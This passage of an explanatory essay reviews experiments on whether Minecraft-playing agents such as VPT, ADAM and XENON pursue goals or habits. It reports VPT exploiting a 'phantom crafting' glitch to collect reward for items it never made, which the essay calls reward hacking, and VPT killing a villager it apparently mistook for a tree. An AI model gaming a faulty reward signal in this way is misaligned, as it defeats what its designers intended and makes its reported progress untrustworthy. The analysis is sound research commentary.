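The common result shows that VPT doesn't follow a rigid sequence that always starts with chopping, but it may still follow a chain of habits. In training, it nearly always had logs in its inventory just before it crafted planks, so being given logs put it at a familiar point in the chain, and it may have continued from there. Jucys and colleagues suggest that in the rare episodes when VPT threw the logs away, chopping trees helped it return to a familiar situation. It could also have dropped them by accident, because its actions are partly random and one wrong key press in a menu can drop an item.

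A more informative test gives the agent something its usual chain of steps doesn't prepare it for. In one such experiment, VPT started with an iron pickaxe, in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It normally starts an episode by chopping a tree and gets an iron pickaxe only after several minutes of work. In training, each diamond earned 8/3 points and each log 1/8, so a diamond was worth about 21 times as much as a log. VPT went for the tree in the first run and the diamond ore in the second.

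Two runs are far too few to estimate how often it would choose the diamond. With one choice of each, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%. Choosing the tree first is also reasonable for an agent seeking diamonds, because the ore will still be there afterwards. Baker and colleagues trained VPT to discount future reward by a factor of 0.999 per tick. Chopping a log first takes about 60 ticks, which lowers the value of the diamond by about 6% (0.999<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.94), or about 0.16 points, while the log earns 0.125 points. The two orders are therefore worth nearly the same.

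This experiment could become a good test if someone ran it many times and recorded what the agent did afterwards. Chopping one log and then mining the diamond would look quite different from chopping four logs, making a crafting table and starting to make a wooden pickaxe while already holding an iron one. But VPT was also rewarded for making the wooden pickaxe, so an agent that did the latter might be pursuing reward as it was trained to.

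Jucys and colleagues ask readers to take these trials "as anecdotes and not as proof", like stories about surprising animal behaviour. VPT picks each action at random according to the probabilities its network gives, so the same starting position can lead to very different episodes.

### The villager under the leaves

The study's best-known result began with a guess about how VPT recognises a tree. Image-recognition networks often rely on features that merely tend to accompany an object, and Jucys and colleagues suspected that VPT might mistake anything brown under green leaves for a trunk. That could include villagers, computer-controlled characters some of whom wear brown.

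The researchers first looked for villagers standing under trees. VPT sometimes attacked them, but they quickly ran away and VPT stopped attacking. The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, leaving the leaves and some logs above its head, and put four invisible barrier blocks around the villager to keep it there. VPT went for this "villager-tree" most of the time and punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes. The researchers don't report the number of episodes.

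The barriers made the experiment possible but also more artificial. In the natural setting, the attack ended when the villager ran away. The barriers prevented that, and they also limited how close the agent could get. The 30% figure therefore comes from a scene that wouldn't occur in ordinary play. The researchers themselves call it contrived, but they still think it shows why we need to understand such agents before trusting them in the real world.

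When two villagers stood under leaves, one on each side, VPT went left in roughly half of about 100 runs and right in roughly half. In several runs it ignored both and ran to some real trees further away, and once it turned round and left in the opposite direction. We would expect an equal split if both villagers looked equally like trees to the network. The few exceptions suggest that no single rule fully describes VPT's behaviour.

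Saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of the picture influences the network's output, also suggest that leaves matter. From a distance, VPT seemed to rely more on a tree's foliage than on its trunk. When a real tree and a villager-tree were both in view, the real one had slightly more influence. Saliency maps are known to be unreliable, although these passed two standard checks. One of the network's early layers also did not clearly separate the villager from the tree.

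The internal signal that distinguishes a tree from open ground can make VPT attack even when no tree is present. Jucys and colleagues recorded the activity of one layer while VPT faced a tree, subtracted its activity in an empty field, and added three times the difference back into the network as the agent played. VPT then kept punching the air. When they reversed the sign, it didn't punch a tree directly in front of it. The method is fairly crude, since the multiplier came from trial and error and the boosted agent could no longer do some things it could do before. But the result does suggest that attacking is closely tied to a cue.

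### A wrong goal or a wrong belief?

Jucys and colleagues call VPT's killing of the villager a case of goal misgeneralization. I think the simpler explanation for most of it is that VPT is seeking wood, which its training rewarded, and mistakes the villager for a tree trunk.

The VPT agent stopped pursuing a villager when it ran, and went back to chopping real trees. In one recorded episode, the agent punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs overhead.

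VPT gave attacking the villager a lower probability than it often gives attacking a real tree, which is above 99.99%. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tried to prevent the killing by blocking every attack with a probability below 99%. The agent then left the villager alone and stopped hitting the air as it ran around. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but the rule left it stuck when it tried to dig down through the grass, so it could not do its task.

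VPT is probably so certain about attacking trees because chopping a log takes 60 ticks of unbroken attacking. An agent with a 99% probability of attacking at each tick would get through all 60 only 55% of the time, compared with 99.4% at 99.99%. Training therefore rewarded near-certainty for chopping. Killing a villager doesn't require an unbroken attack, so an agent can still do it with a much lower probability of attacking at each tick.

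Mistaking the villager for a trunk doesn't explain why VPT kept punching. A log breaks after about three seconds, but 20 punches take around ten because a villager can take damage only about twice a second. An agent that kept track of results would have had time to notice that the supposed trunk wasn't breaking. VPT's memory lasts only six seconds, so it may have forgotten the early punches by the time it landed the last ones. The persistence looks like habit, but an agent with a goal and such a short memory might do the same.

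One detail from the saliency experiments fits habit somewhat better. VPT normally checks its inventory after attacking a tree. In one episode it attacked the villager-tree and then opened its inventory, which was empty. The network's output depended most on the first hotbar slot, the off-hand slot and the crafting area, where wood would matter if the agent had any. The agent seems to have moved on to the next step even though the last one had produced no wood. But this was a single episode, and a person who wasn't sure whether the log had dropped might also open the inventory to check.

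Jucys and colleagues also briefly tested STEVE-1, the instruction-following agent built from VPT. When told to chop trees in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. They take this as a sign that such behaviour may be common. This is weaker evidence than the villager case, because village houses often contain real logs, which an agent looking for wood could reasonably take.

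### A crafting table that doesn't work

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes phantom crafting, another failure from the VPT project, which happened during training. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. The game doesn't count this as crafting, and the player can't use the item. But VPT's reward program checked the inventory, so it rewarded the agent for the phantom item as if it were real.

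During reinforcement learning, the agent found this glitch and used it to collect the reward for a crafting table without spending any wood, which left it without a table for making a wooden pickaxe. The glitch appeared when the researchers started reinforcement learning directly from the foundation model, but not when they started from the early-game model, as they did for the agent that Jucys and colleagues tested.

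The published rewards suggest why the starting point mattered. A crafting table earned 1 point whether it was real or phantom, but a real one also let the agent go on to get a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe and a furnace, worth another 4 points in total. For example, if an agent with a real table got all four in 1% of episodes, the real table would be worth only 0.04 points more on average than the phantom, which uses no wood and takes less time. If the agent got them in half of its episodes, the difference would be 2 points, and the phantom would be the worse choice. This agrees with the researchers' hypothesis that the early-game model was less likely to get stuck exploiting the glitch because it was already better at gathering and crafting.

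The two accounts of this training run are hard to reconcile. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers suspected phantom crafting was the main reason training from the foundation model failed to teach even the steps needed for a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues report that an agent trained from the foundation model learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, then failed to smelt the iron. Iron ore has no crafting recipe and takes a stone pickaxe to mine, so that agent must have been making real tools. The accounts may describe different runs or different versions of the reward, but neither source confirms this.

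Phantom crafting is evidence of what the reward reinforced. The designers wanted a usable table, but the agent was rewarded for having a table in its inventory. While that reward continued, using the glitch was an accurate response to a faulty signal, which researchers call reward hacking. We therefore can't infer from it whether the final, frozen VPT has a goal. But it is a reason not to assume that "get a crafting table" means the same to the agent as it does to a person. In a test with a changed recipe, an experimenter should check that a new pickaxe can mine stone before counting it as a success.

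### One checkpoint

Jucys and colleagues studied only one checkpoint, a saved set of weights from a single training run, and compare their position to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". Networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training often perform equally well in familiar situations but behave differently in unfamiliar ones. The researchers think retrained copies of VPT would probably vary in how they treat the villager-tree, in which case the 30% may apply only to this copy.

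They found a related limit when they searched for the parts of the network that control the agent's actions. They switched off each of 8,192 internal outputs in turn, for every frame of a 300-frame recording, and measured how the probability of attacking changed. Switching one off made a noticeable difference only when the agent was already unsure whether to attack. It had no effect when the probability was close to 0% or 100%. Disturbances of this size are therefore most likely to show when the agent is undecided. A test run while the agent is in front of a tree, and already likely to attack, could easily miss them.

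It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the villager experiment on another copy of VPT. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested agents related to VPT, but under Minecraft's normal rules. It measured the share of stages each agent completed across 12 chains of tasks. VPT's foundation model completed 4.1%, STEVE-1 completed 8.4%, and a program that did nothing completed 1.5%, so some stages evidently needed no action. The foundation model had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produced the diamond-mining agent, so its score is weak evidence about that agent.

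The benchmark also shows why these agents are hard to test with altered rules. Many runs ended early, at collecting wood or crafting, so the later stages weren't observed. If an agent rarely makes a wooden pickaxe under the normal recipe, its failure to make one under a new recipe reveals little. The VPT agent that gets an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes is much better suited to these tests.

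## What happens when crafting recipes change?

Researchers have changed Minecraft's recipes for agents built around a language model, and some of those agents learn the new recipes well. None of this work changes recipes for a policy that, like VPT, plays from pixels with a keyboard and mouse. The dirt pickaxe is therefore still a thought experiment for such policies, although we would learn the most by testing it on them.

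The most direct evidence comes from two agents, ADAM and XENON. Both adapt without retraining their language model because they store what they learn outside it.

### How ADAM works out a recipe

ADAM (Yu and Lu, 2024) is an agent that starts with no list of recipes and works them out by experiment. It combines GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from early 2024, with ready-made functions for 41 actions, such as gathering logs or crafting planks. GPT-4 Turbo's training data presumably included a lot about Minecraft, so Yu and Lu replaced the names of the actions with letters. ADAM can perform action b, for example, but has to discover that b turns logs into planks.

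At the start, only gathering logs is available, and new items unlock further actions. ADAM learns what an action does in four steps:

1. It starts a fresh copy of the game holding every kind of item it has come across so far, performs the action, and records what it lost and gained. It repeats this several times, because an action such as mining can fail or bring in extra items.
2. The language model reads these records and guesses which items the action needs and which it produces.
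3. ADAM starts again with only the guessed items. If the product never appears, the guess has left something out, so the language model guesses again. If it keeps failing, ADAM collects new samples.
4. ADAM takes away one of the guessed items at a time and repeats the action. If the product appears even once without an item, ADAM drops that item from the recipe. If the product never appears within a set number of tries, the item stays.

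In Yu and Lu's example, the language model guesses that planks require logs and a crafting table. ADAM then tries to make planks without each item. It fails without logs but succeeds without the table, so it keeps only logs as a requirement.

ADAM joins the results into a graph, its own version of the technology tree. In the normal game, this graph differed from the true one by about 2 links on average, while an empty graph would differ by 32. When someone asks for a diamond, the language model uses the graph to split the task into subgoals, then chooses actions one by one, starting with an empty inventory.

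ADAM's experiments are easier than a player's would be. Each sample begins with every item seen so far, so the right ingredients are often already in the inventory, and ADAM only has to check which ones are gone afterwards. If a pickaxe needed dirt instead of planks, a player would have to think of dirt and go and dig some, while ADAM would only need to have picked some up at some point.

### ADAM with altered recipes

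Yu and Lu then changed some of the recipes so that the game no longer matched what GPT-4 Turbo had learned about Minecraft. They published the changes only as a diagram of the technology tree, with red arrows for removed requirements and blue arrows for added ones.

Each agent had three attempts of up to 200 steps, where a step is one action such as gathering logs. The table gives the average number of steps in the altered game, with the number of successful attempts in brackets.

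| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAM | 28 (3) | 52 (3) | 94 (3) | 109 (2) |
| ADAM, running samples in parallel | 15 (3) | 31 (3) | 54 (3) | 61 (2) |
| Voyager | 95 (2) | 152 (2) | never | never |
| Voyager, with the test tasks added to its curriculum | 108 (2) | 176 (1) | never | never |
| ReAct | 91 (2) | 139 (1) | never | never |
| Reflexion | 76 (2) | 120 (2) | never | never |
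| AutoGPT | 82 (2) | 124 (1) | never | never |

ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT are general methods for turning a language model into an agent. ReAct makes the model write out its reasoning between actions, Reflexion adds reflection on earlier attempts, and AutoGPT splits a task into subtasks. Yu and Lu connected all three to ADAM's actions.

ADAM reached diamonds in two of its three attempts, while no baseline got further than raw iron. Yu and Lu report that ADAM obtained raw iron 4.6 times faster than the leading baseline. This figure probably describes the parallel version of ADAM. Their other main speed claim is that ADAM reached diamonds 2.2 times as fast in the normal game, which matches the parallel version's 34 steps against 75 for the faster version of Voyager. Ordinary ADAM needed 68 steps, which is only 1.1 times as fast. For stone tools in the altered game, the parallel version was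 3.9 times as fast as the quickest baseline, and ordinary ADAM was 2.3 times as fast.

Three of the baselines, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, never made an iron tool in either the normal or the altered game, so their results don't show how the new recipes affect this stage. Voyager did worse with the new recipes. In the normal game it made iron tools in all three attempts and needed 8 steps to make a wooden tool, compared with 95 after the change.

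But when Voyager fails to craft something, it receives a message listing the missing ingredients, for example seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. Yu and Lu kept these messages in the altered game even though they might no longer match the recipes. If Voyager went on collecting the old ingredients, it may have been following outdated messages rather than acting from habit.

The samples are also small. Two successes in three trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and no successes in three trials with a rate as high as 71%. ADAM is probably better than Voyager at making iron tools, since it succeeded every time and Voyager's two versions failed all six times, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

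ADAM also slowed down, taking 109 steps to get a diamond instead of 68. Perhaps the altered tree was harder to explore. GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge of Minecraft may also have hindered it, because Yu and Lu hid the names of the actions but not the items.

Yu and Lu tested how prior knowledge of Minecraft affects ADAM by swapping its language model. GPT-4 Turbo, whose guesses ADAM checked by experiment, succeeded in all 35 cases with both the normal and the altered recipes. Llama-2-70B, a weaker model, succeeded in 23 cases in the normal game and 16 in the altered one. After further training on Minecraft's real recipes, it succeeded in 27 cases in the normal game, where those recipes applied, but only 15 in the altered one.

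ADAM started the altered game with an empty graph, so it had no recipes of its own to unlearn. The test shows that it can learn unfamiliar rules from scratch, but not how it responds when a recipe that has always worked stops working. That case matters most for telling whether an agent is pursuing a goal or repeating a habit.

### How XENON decides what went wrong

*Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces XENON, an agent that starts with a mostly wrong list of recipes and is designed to correct it using only whether each attempt succeeded or failed. Its planner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open language model.

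One of XENON's two records is a dependency graph, which lists the items and quantities that each item supposedly requires. The language model writes the first version, which had the right ingredients for 23% of items and the right quantities as well for 8%. About 8% of the items it listed don't exist in Minecraft. Three human-written plans, for an iron sword, a golden sword and a diamond, supply some correct entries. When XENON first obtains an item, it replaces the guessed requirements with what it actually used up.

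The other record counts how often each action has succeeded and failed for each item. XENON's only actions are mining, crafting and smelting. XENON rejects an action for an item once the failures outnumber the successes by two. If an action has worked before and XENON hasn't rejected it, XENON uses it again without consulting the language model. Otherwise the model chooses from the actions that remain.

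When an attempt to craft a pickaxe fails, either the ingredients or the action could be wrong. XENON keeps the ingredients the same while it tries the three possible actions. If it rejects all three, it treats the ingredients as wrong, changes them, and clears the failure counts so that it can try every action again. For an item it has never obtained, XENON changes the ingredients only after at least six failures, two for each action.

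XENON finds new ingredients without asking the language model. It picks the three items with the most similar names from those it has already obtained, and tries their ingredients in growing quantities. If several revisions fail, it collects eight of every material that any successful recipe has used and tries again. It also stops treating the missing item as an ingredient of anything else, in case the language model invented it.

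XENON rejects an action only after two failures because its controller may fail even when the plan is right. This slows learning. Lee and colleagues found that XENON needed about 1,400 steps to learn the normal recipes with three available actions and about 10,000 with 45, because it has to reject every action before it revises an ingredient.

XENON would struggle to learn the dirt pickaxe recipe because it takes new ingredients from recipes that have already worked. It would propose dirt only if another recipe had used it. Otherwise, it would succeed only if it happened to be carrying dirt when it tried again. XENON had this problem with redstone, a mineral used in compasses and pistons. In the full game, with STEVE-1 as its controller, XENON learned none of the six redstone recipes because it never discovered that redstone could be an ingredient. With a more capable controller that gathered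 more materials, it learned five of the six.

### Seven changed rules in a text world

Lee and colleagues changed the recipes only in MC-TextWorld, the text simulator in which an action always succeeds if the agent has the right items and chooses the right verb. They score an agent by comparing its dependency graph with the game's real rules for 67 goal items:

accuracy = (1/67) × Σ [R<sub>agent</sub>(v) = R<sub>game</sub>(v)]

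Here R(v) is the full list of items and quantities required for item v. The bracket is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the 67 goal items. An agent that lists two iron ingots for a pickaxe that takes three gets no credit for that item. A score of 0.97 means 65 correct entries out of 67.

Lee and colleagues changed the rules in three ways. In the first, they replaced one required ingredient with an item drawn at random from a pool of candidates, and the agent still had to craft the product. In the second, they kept the ingredients but made the agent mine or smelt the product, so it might have to smelt something that players normally craft. In the third, they changed both the ingredients and the action.

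Each version had three levels, and each level kept the changed items from the level below and added more. With normal rules, an agent could obtain 16 of the goal items using only its starting knowledge, meaning the language model's guesses and the human-written plans. This number fell to 14 at level 1, 11 at level 2 and 9 at level 3, where seven items had new rules.

XENON's accuracy stayed near 0.97 at every level. To see which part of the system was responsible, Lee and colleagues either removed its correction rules or had the language model try to make the corrections itself. The table gives accuracy after 3,000 steps, averaged over 15 runs, with all changes at level 3.

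| What corrects the ingredients | What corrects the actions | Normal rules | New ingredients | New actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's rule | XENON's rule | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON's rule | language model | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON's rule | nothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| language model | XENON's rule | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| nothing | XENON's rule | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
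| nothing | nothing | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

When the language model corrected the ingredients and XENON's own rule still handled the actions, accuracy was 0.57 under normal rules and 0.30 when ingredients changed. The model often repeats itself. In one example with normal recipes, it proposed making an iron nugget from iron ore and a crafting table, which failed. Its prompt then showed that failure and several working recipes, but it proposed the same ingredients again.

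Changing a few recipes can greatly reduce what an agent learns, because later items depend on earlier ones. When nothing corrected the ingredients, changing seven items lowered the agent's share of correct entries from 0.53 to 0.13, a loss of about 27 entries. An agent that can't make a stone pickaxe, for example, never gets iron, so it can't learn any recipe that uses iron.

The language model's corrections added about 3 correct entries under normal rules and about 11 when the ingredients had changed, raising accuracy in the latter case from 0.13 to 0.30. They didn't help when the required action had changed. If an item now needed smelting, the language model didn't find this out, and accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.12. Lee and colleagues used a model with only 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Even this model did better in a simple cooking game, where its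 self-correction brought the success rate to 75%, compared with 100% for XENON.

Lee and colleagues also ran adapted versions of earlier agents. DECKARD (2023) uses a language model to predict recipes and replaces a prediction only when it obtains the item, so it never revises a prediction that keeps failing. Its accuracy fell as more rules changed, and an agent whose language model tried to correct everything did not do significantly better.

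The ADAM baseline is harder to interpret. According to Lee and colleagues, the original ADAM explored with 32 of each material and one of each tool already in its inventory. In their tests, ADAM had to start with nothing and collect eight of every known material before trying a new item. In the full game, the STEVE-1 controller never collected more than seven pieces of gold in an episode, so ADAM never tried anything new and scored about 0.1. It scored about 0.6 with a better controller. The results show how much ADAM's method relied on free supplies, but they don't show that the method is bad, since Yu and Lu didn't design it for an empty inventory.

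Another experiment more closely resembled a familiar recipe suddenly failing. Lee and colleagues let the agents play for 1,500 steps under normal rules, then changed the rules for seven items. XENON relearned all seven in every version. When only the ingredients changed, the adapted ADAM relearned 83%, the self-correcting language model 80% and DECKARD 49%, but these three relearned none when the actions changed.

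However, the experimenters told the agents which items had new rules, though not what the rules were, so the agents didn't have to notice that anything had changed.

XENON's counting rule suggests that it could be slow to detect a changed recipe. If the ingredients for a stone pickaxe change after it has crafted ten successfully, it will keep trying to craft with the old ones until it has failed 12 times. It will then fail twice each with mining and smelting before it reconsiders the ingredients. That makes 16 failures, compared with 6 if it had no earlier successes. Like the overtrained rat, XENON persists longer the more often an action has succeeded, though it does eventually give up.

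In another test, each agent started with a perfect list of the normal recipes, but the game used the altered ones. XENON obtained far more of the goal items within one episode than the baselines did. This is probably the best evidence that XENON can recover from outdated knowledge it is confident in, since it had to discover the mismatch by failing.

It is unclear how much of this would hold in the full game. XENON's accuracy there was about 0.6 with STEVE-1 under normal recipes. Lee and colleagues also tested a planner that always produced a correct plan, in a version of the game with ores at their natural rarity. It succeeded in 27% of iron tasks and no diamond tasks, because the controller couldn't find the ore. The effect of a changed recipe would be very hard to detect in success rates that low. Mars, a benchmark built on Crafter, also changes dependencies, along with terrain and survival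 rules.

### Trusting memory or a manual over the game

Much larger language models can also rely too much on memorized knowledge of Minecraft, even when the recipes are unchanged. *MMG2Skill* (Che, Xiong et al., 2026) tested agents that see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard through a language model. One task was to craft wheat, and the inventory held a stack of hay bales, which players can turn back into wheat.

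Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified a yellow item as possible wheat seeds. It reasoned that players get wheat only by harvesting, briefly considered whether it was missing something, and declared the task impossible on its first move. Putting one of the yellow items into the crafting grid would have shown whether they could make wheat. Given instructions that Che and colleagues' system had extracted from an online guide, the same model recognised the yellow items as hay bales and crafted the wheat.

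In another task, the model had to make a stick and had 32 pieces of bamboo, enough for several. It knew the usual recipe with planks and spent all 60 of its steps looking for wood.

These two cases combine wrong recipe knowledge with poor perception. The agent with hay bales might have remembered the recipe if it had recognised the bales. Che and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But they show that an agent with a clear goal can fail because it is too sure of what it knows. If the recipe for a wooden pickaxe changed to dirt, the same agent might well search for planks until it ran out of steps, and an observer could mistake this for habit.

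Giving the agent a guide doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Across the Minecraft tasks and six language models, average success was 43.9% without a guide and 42.2% with the raw guide in the prompt. It rose to 66.1% when the system turned the guide into short instructions and revised them after failed attempts. Part of that gain may come from the up to five extra attempts. With the short instructions but no revision, success was 43.9%.

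Agents can also make the opposite mistake and trust a manual over the game. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed games to test language-model agents, including one in which the agent must craft a weapon and defeat a boss. Agents received a correct guide, a guide with a recipe that doesn't make any valid weapon, or no guide. The table shows the share of 100 tasks that the agents completed with a simple reasoning prompt. The human figures come from a study with five people.

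| Player | Correct guide | Wrong recipe | No guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 61% | 44% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 69% | 26% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 44% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 16% | 10% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 45% | 19% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini did slightly worse with a guide containing a wrong recipe than with no guide, though the 4-point gap over 100 tasks could be chance. The other models still gained something from the flawed guide, presumably because the rest of it was right. But all five models lost much more than the humans did. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest current models may do better.

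An agent can notice a problem and still not adapt. In Fu and colleagues' cooking game, the guide said to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent saw raw corn for sale at the store but decided not to buy it because the guide said that corn came from the farm, and it carried on without any. Warning agents that the guide might be wrong raised success in the game from 48% to 60% when stored ingredients had gone missing, but lowered it from 65% to 58% when the guide was accurate.

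Tests with changed recipes are harder to score because giving up can be the right answer. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) contains Minecraft crafting tasks that use the normal recipes, 17% of which were made impossible by removing key materials. An agent passes those tasks only by declaring them impossible. An experimenter who changes a recipe therefore has to check that the goal is still reachable and decide in advance how to score an agent that gives up.

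### What adapts?

ADAM and XENON both get their goals from their designers. Yu and Lu tell ADAM which item to get. Lee and colleagues give XENON a list of 67 items to learn about, and a fixed rule picks the next one to try, favouring items that XENON has revised least and that seem to need the fewest others. The designers also wrote the revision procedures. ADAM's procedure removes one item at a time, while XENON's counts failures and substitutes ingredients.

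The language model contributes very little to XENON's final accuracy. When Lee and colleagues swapped in a model about half the size and cut the human-written plans from three to one, accuracy stayed close to perfect.

In another test, agents had the correct recipes and only needed to choose the right action for each item on the way to a redstone goal. The language model never succeeded on its own, even when it reflected on its failures. Random choice worked well when there were few actions, as long as the agent kept a record of which ones had repeatedly failed. When the language model chose only from actions the record had not ruled out, it succeeded every time, even with 45 to choose from. The language model made the search faster, but only because the record kept it from repeating its mistakes.

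ADAM depends more on its language model, which has to interpret the samples. When Yu and Lu used Llama-2-13B, which they had trained further on Minecraft recipes, ADAM succeeded in 5 of 35 cases under normal recipes and in none under altered ones. But even in ADAM, a written procedure checks every guess the model makes.

Success in these tests is therefore very weak evidence about whether goals can arise in a trained network. A satnav also finds another route when a road closes, because its designers wrote a search algorithm and the driver typed in a destination. Its rerouting is not evidence that training a neural network on driving videos produces a goal of reaching a destination.

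One reply is that the whole system is the agent, including its graph, failure counts and search rule. From the outside, XENON tries to get an item, finds that the usual method no longer works, and looks for another. This counts as goal-directed behaviour, and XENON also meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent without any retraining. People use notebooks and checklists too, and we still say the person has the goal.

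This reply seems right if the question is how the system will behave. Somebody who uses XENON to collect diamonds has no reason to care which component finds the new recipe. But the system can adapt only to the kinds of change its designers provided for. If a pickaxe could be crafted only at night, XENON would have no way to record this. It would keep changing the ingredients and the actions, and if it succeeded one night, it would attribute the success to the ingredients and actions it had just used.

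The reply also doesn't address whether training can produce this kind of flexibility without anyone writing it in, which is what makes VPT interesting. The most relevant results are those in which the language model did the revising. Under changed ingredients, Qwen's own corrections raised the number of correct entries from about 9 to 20, so a small network can correct some of its recipes using evidence in its prompt. The prompt still supplied the goal, though.

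These results are also hard to carry over to a policy that acts from pixels. ADAM and XENON craft with a single command, whereas VPT would also have to handle the crafting menu. ADAM and XENON check the inventory to see whether a recipe worked, but this check once gave a wrong result because of VPT's phantom crafting. XENON must fail at least six times before it treats a new item's ingredients as possibly wrong, which works because it keeps a permanent count of failures. VPT's memory is so short that it would have to react to a failed recipe almost immediately unless the evidence stayed on the screen.

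## What happens when the game looks different or starts in another biome?

An experimenter can put an agent in an unfamiliar situation without changing any recipes. If stone is given the texture of sand, every block still behaves as before, so the best route to a diamond still runs through wooden, stone and iron tools. The agent only has to recognise stone by its new look. If the textures stay normal but the agent starts in a desert with no trees in sight, it can recognise everything around it, but wood is far away and another way of getting tools may be a better plan.

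In the formula from Daw and colleagues, a new texture changes neither T, the consequences of actions, nor R, the rewards. It changes only how each situation looks. A new biome also leaves T and R alone, unlike the Mars benchmark, which changes what the terrain does. But it puts the agent in a different situation s, where a different action may have the highest value. An agent with enough practice at desert starts would choose well there from habit. A new biome therefore provides evidence about goals only if the best plan is different there and the agent's training didn't cover it. Very few published tests meet both conditions.

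### Crafter with new trees and cows

Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation into the Open World Survival Game Crafter*, ran the cleanest test of a change in appearance alone. They drew four versions of the objects that Crafter agents interact with most, including trees, cows, stones and zombies. Agents trained for a million steps in games where version one was the most common or the only version, then played in games that contained only the other three.

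The Crafter score runs from 0 to 100. It averages the logarithms of the success rates on the 22 achievements, so a small gain on a rare achievement counts for more than the same gain on a common one. The table shows the score in the training game, followed by the score with the new versions, averaged over ten training runs.

| Share of objects in training with a new look | Plain network | Plain network with memory | Network that compares patches of the picture |
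|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 5.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |
| 3% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 11.9 → 8.2 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| 6% | 10.9 → 8.6 | 11.4 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.9 |
| 12% | 10.1 → 9.1 | 11.5 → 10.1 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
| 24% | 9.9 → 9.2 | 10.7 → 10.4 | 9.8 → 9.2 |
| 48% | 9.9 → 10.0 | 11.5 → 11.4 | 9.6 → 10.6 |

Agents that had never encountered the new versions lost between a quarter and a half of their score. Stanić and colleagues think the remaining score came from chance and from things that still looked the same, such as water. Agents lost nothing if they had encountered the new versions about half the time.

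In CoinRun, varying 2% of the training levels helped a lot, but in Crafter, 3% exposure did not help the plain network. The CoinRun agent perhaps had less to learn, since the coin looked the same wherever it was, whereas the Crafter agent had to learn what three new pictures of every object meant.

We can learn almost nothing about an agent's goals from these failures. An agent that doesn't recognise a cow will go hungry whether it is seeking food or repeating a habit that the sight of a cow triggers. VPT made the opposite error when it mistook a villager under leaves for a tree, and that result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

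Another experiment suggests that changing how the game looks can also hide an agent's progress from it. An agent without memory unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements, apparently because the inventory at the bottom of the screen showed how far it had got. When Stanić and colleagues trained agents without that display, scores fell from 10.3 to 6.9 for the plain network and from 10.4 to 7.7 for the version with memory. These agents never had the display, so the result doesn't show what a frozen policy would do if its inventory vanished. But VPT also seems to track its progress from the hotbar. Redrawing the stone pickaxe icon could leave such an agent unable to tell which step comes next, and an observer might take that for a loss of purpose.

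Texture changes for frozen policies in full Minecraft are harder to find, since the MineRL organisers retrained every entry after remapping the textures.

### New weather, light and terrain

*MineDojo* (2022) comes closer to testing the effect of appearance in Minecraft itself. It introduced a large set of Minecraft tasks and MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a gameplay video matches a written description. This score can replace a hand-written reward, so the agent's reward rises as its video looks more like "milk a cow". *MineDojo* compared MineCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP, which matches ordinary pictures with text and had no extra training on Minecraft videos.

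Agents trained with MineCLIP coped better than agents trained with CLIP when the terrain, weather and lighting differed from those in training. This is probably because Minecraft's animals look very different from real ones, so CLIP's signals can mislead an agent. The result shows that training on the right pictures helps, but it is weaker evidence that the better agents are robust, since they could beat the CLIP agents and still perform much worse in rain than in the training conditions. The test also combines visual changes, such as rain and darkness, with new terrain, which can also alter where the animals are and how to reach them.

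### SIMA 2 in a game it never trained on

Moving an agent to a different game is a much larger change. *SIMA 2* tested its agent on 50 types of Minecraft task, covering fighting, gathering and making tools, with 15 starting configurations for each. The blocks, the menus and many of the mechanics were all new to the agent.

SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 types, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two, digging dirt and killing a spider. A type probably counts as completed after one success in 15 attempts, so SIMA 2's overall success rate could be as high as 52% or much lower. It was at least about 10%, because it was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's.

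People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of first attempts at 16 of the tasks. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing people with the agents, because people tended to run out of time while the agents tended to explore badly.

Skill with the controls probably carried over. Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in the games that SIMA 2 trained on, so a language model doesn't get this skill from text. Knowledge probably carried over too. SIMA 1 struggled to recognise a campfire in ASKA, another game outside its training, although it had seen campfires elsewhere. SIMA 2 noticed something in the distance, reasoned that it might be a campfire, and went to check.

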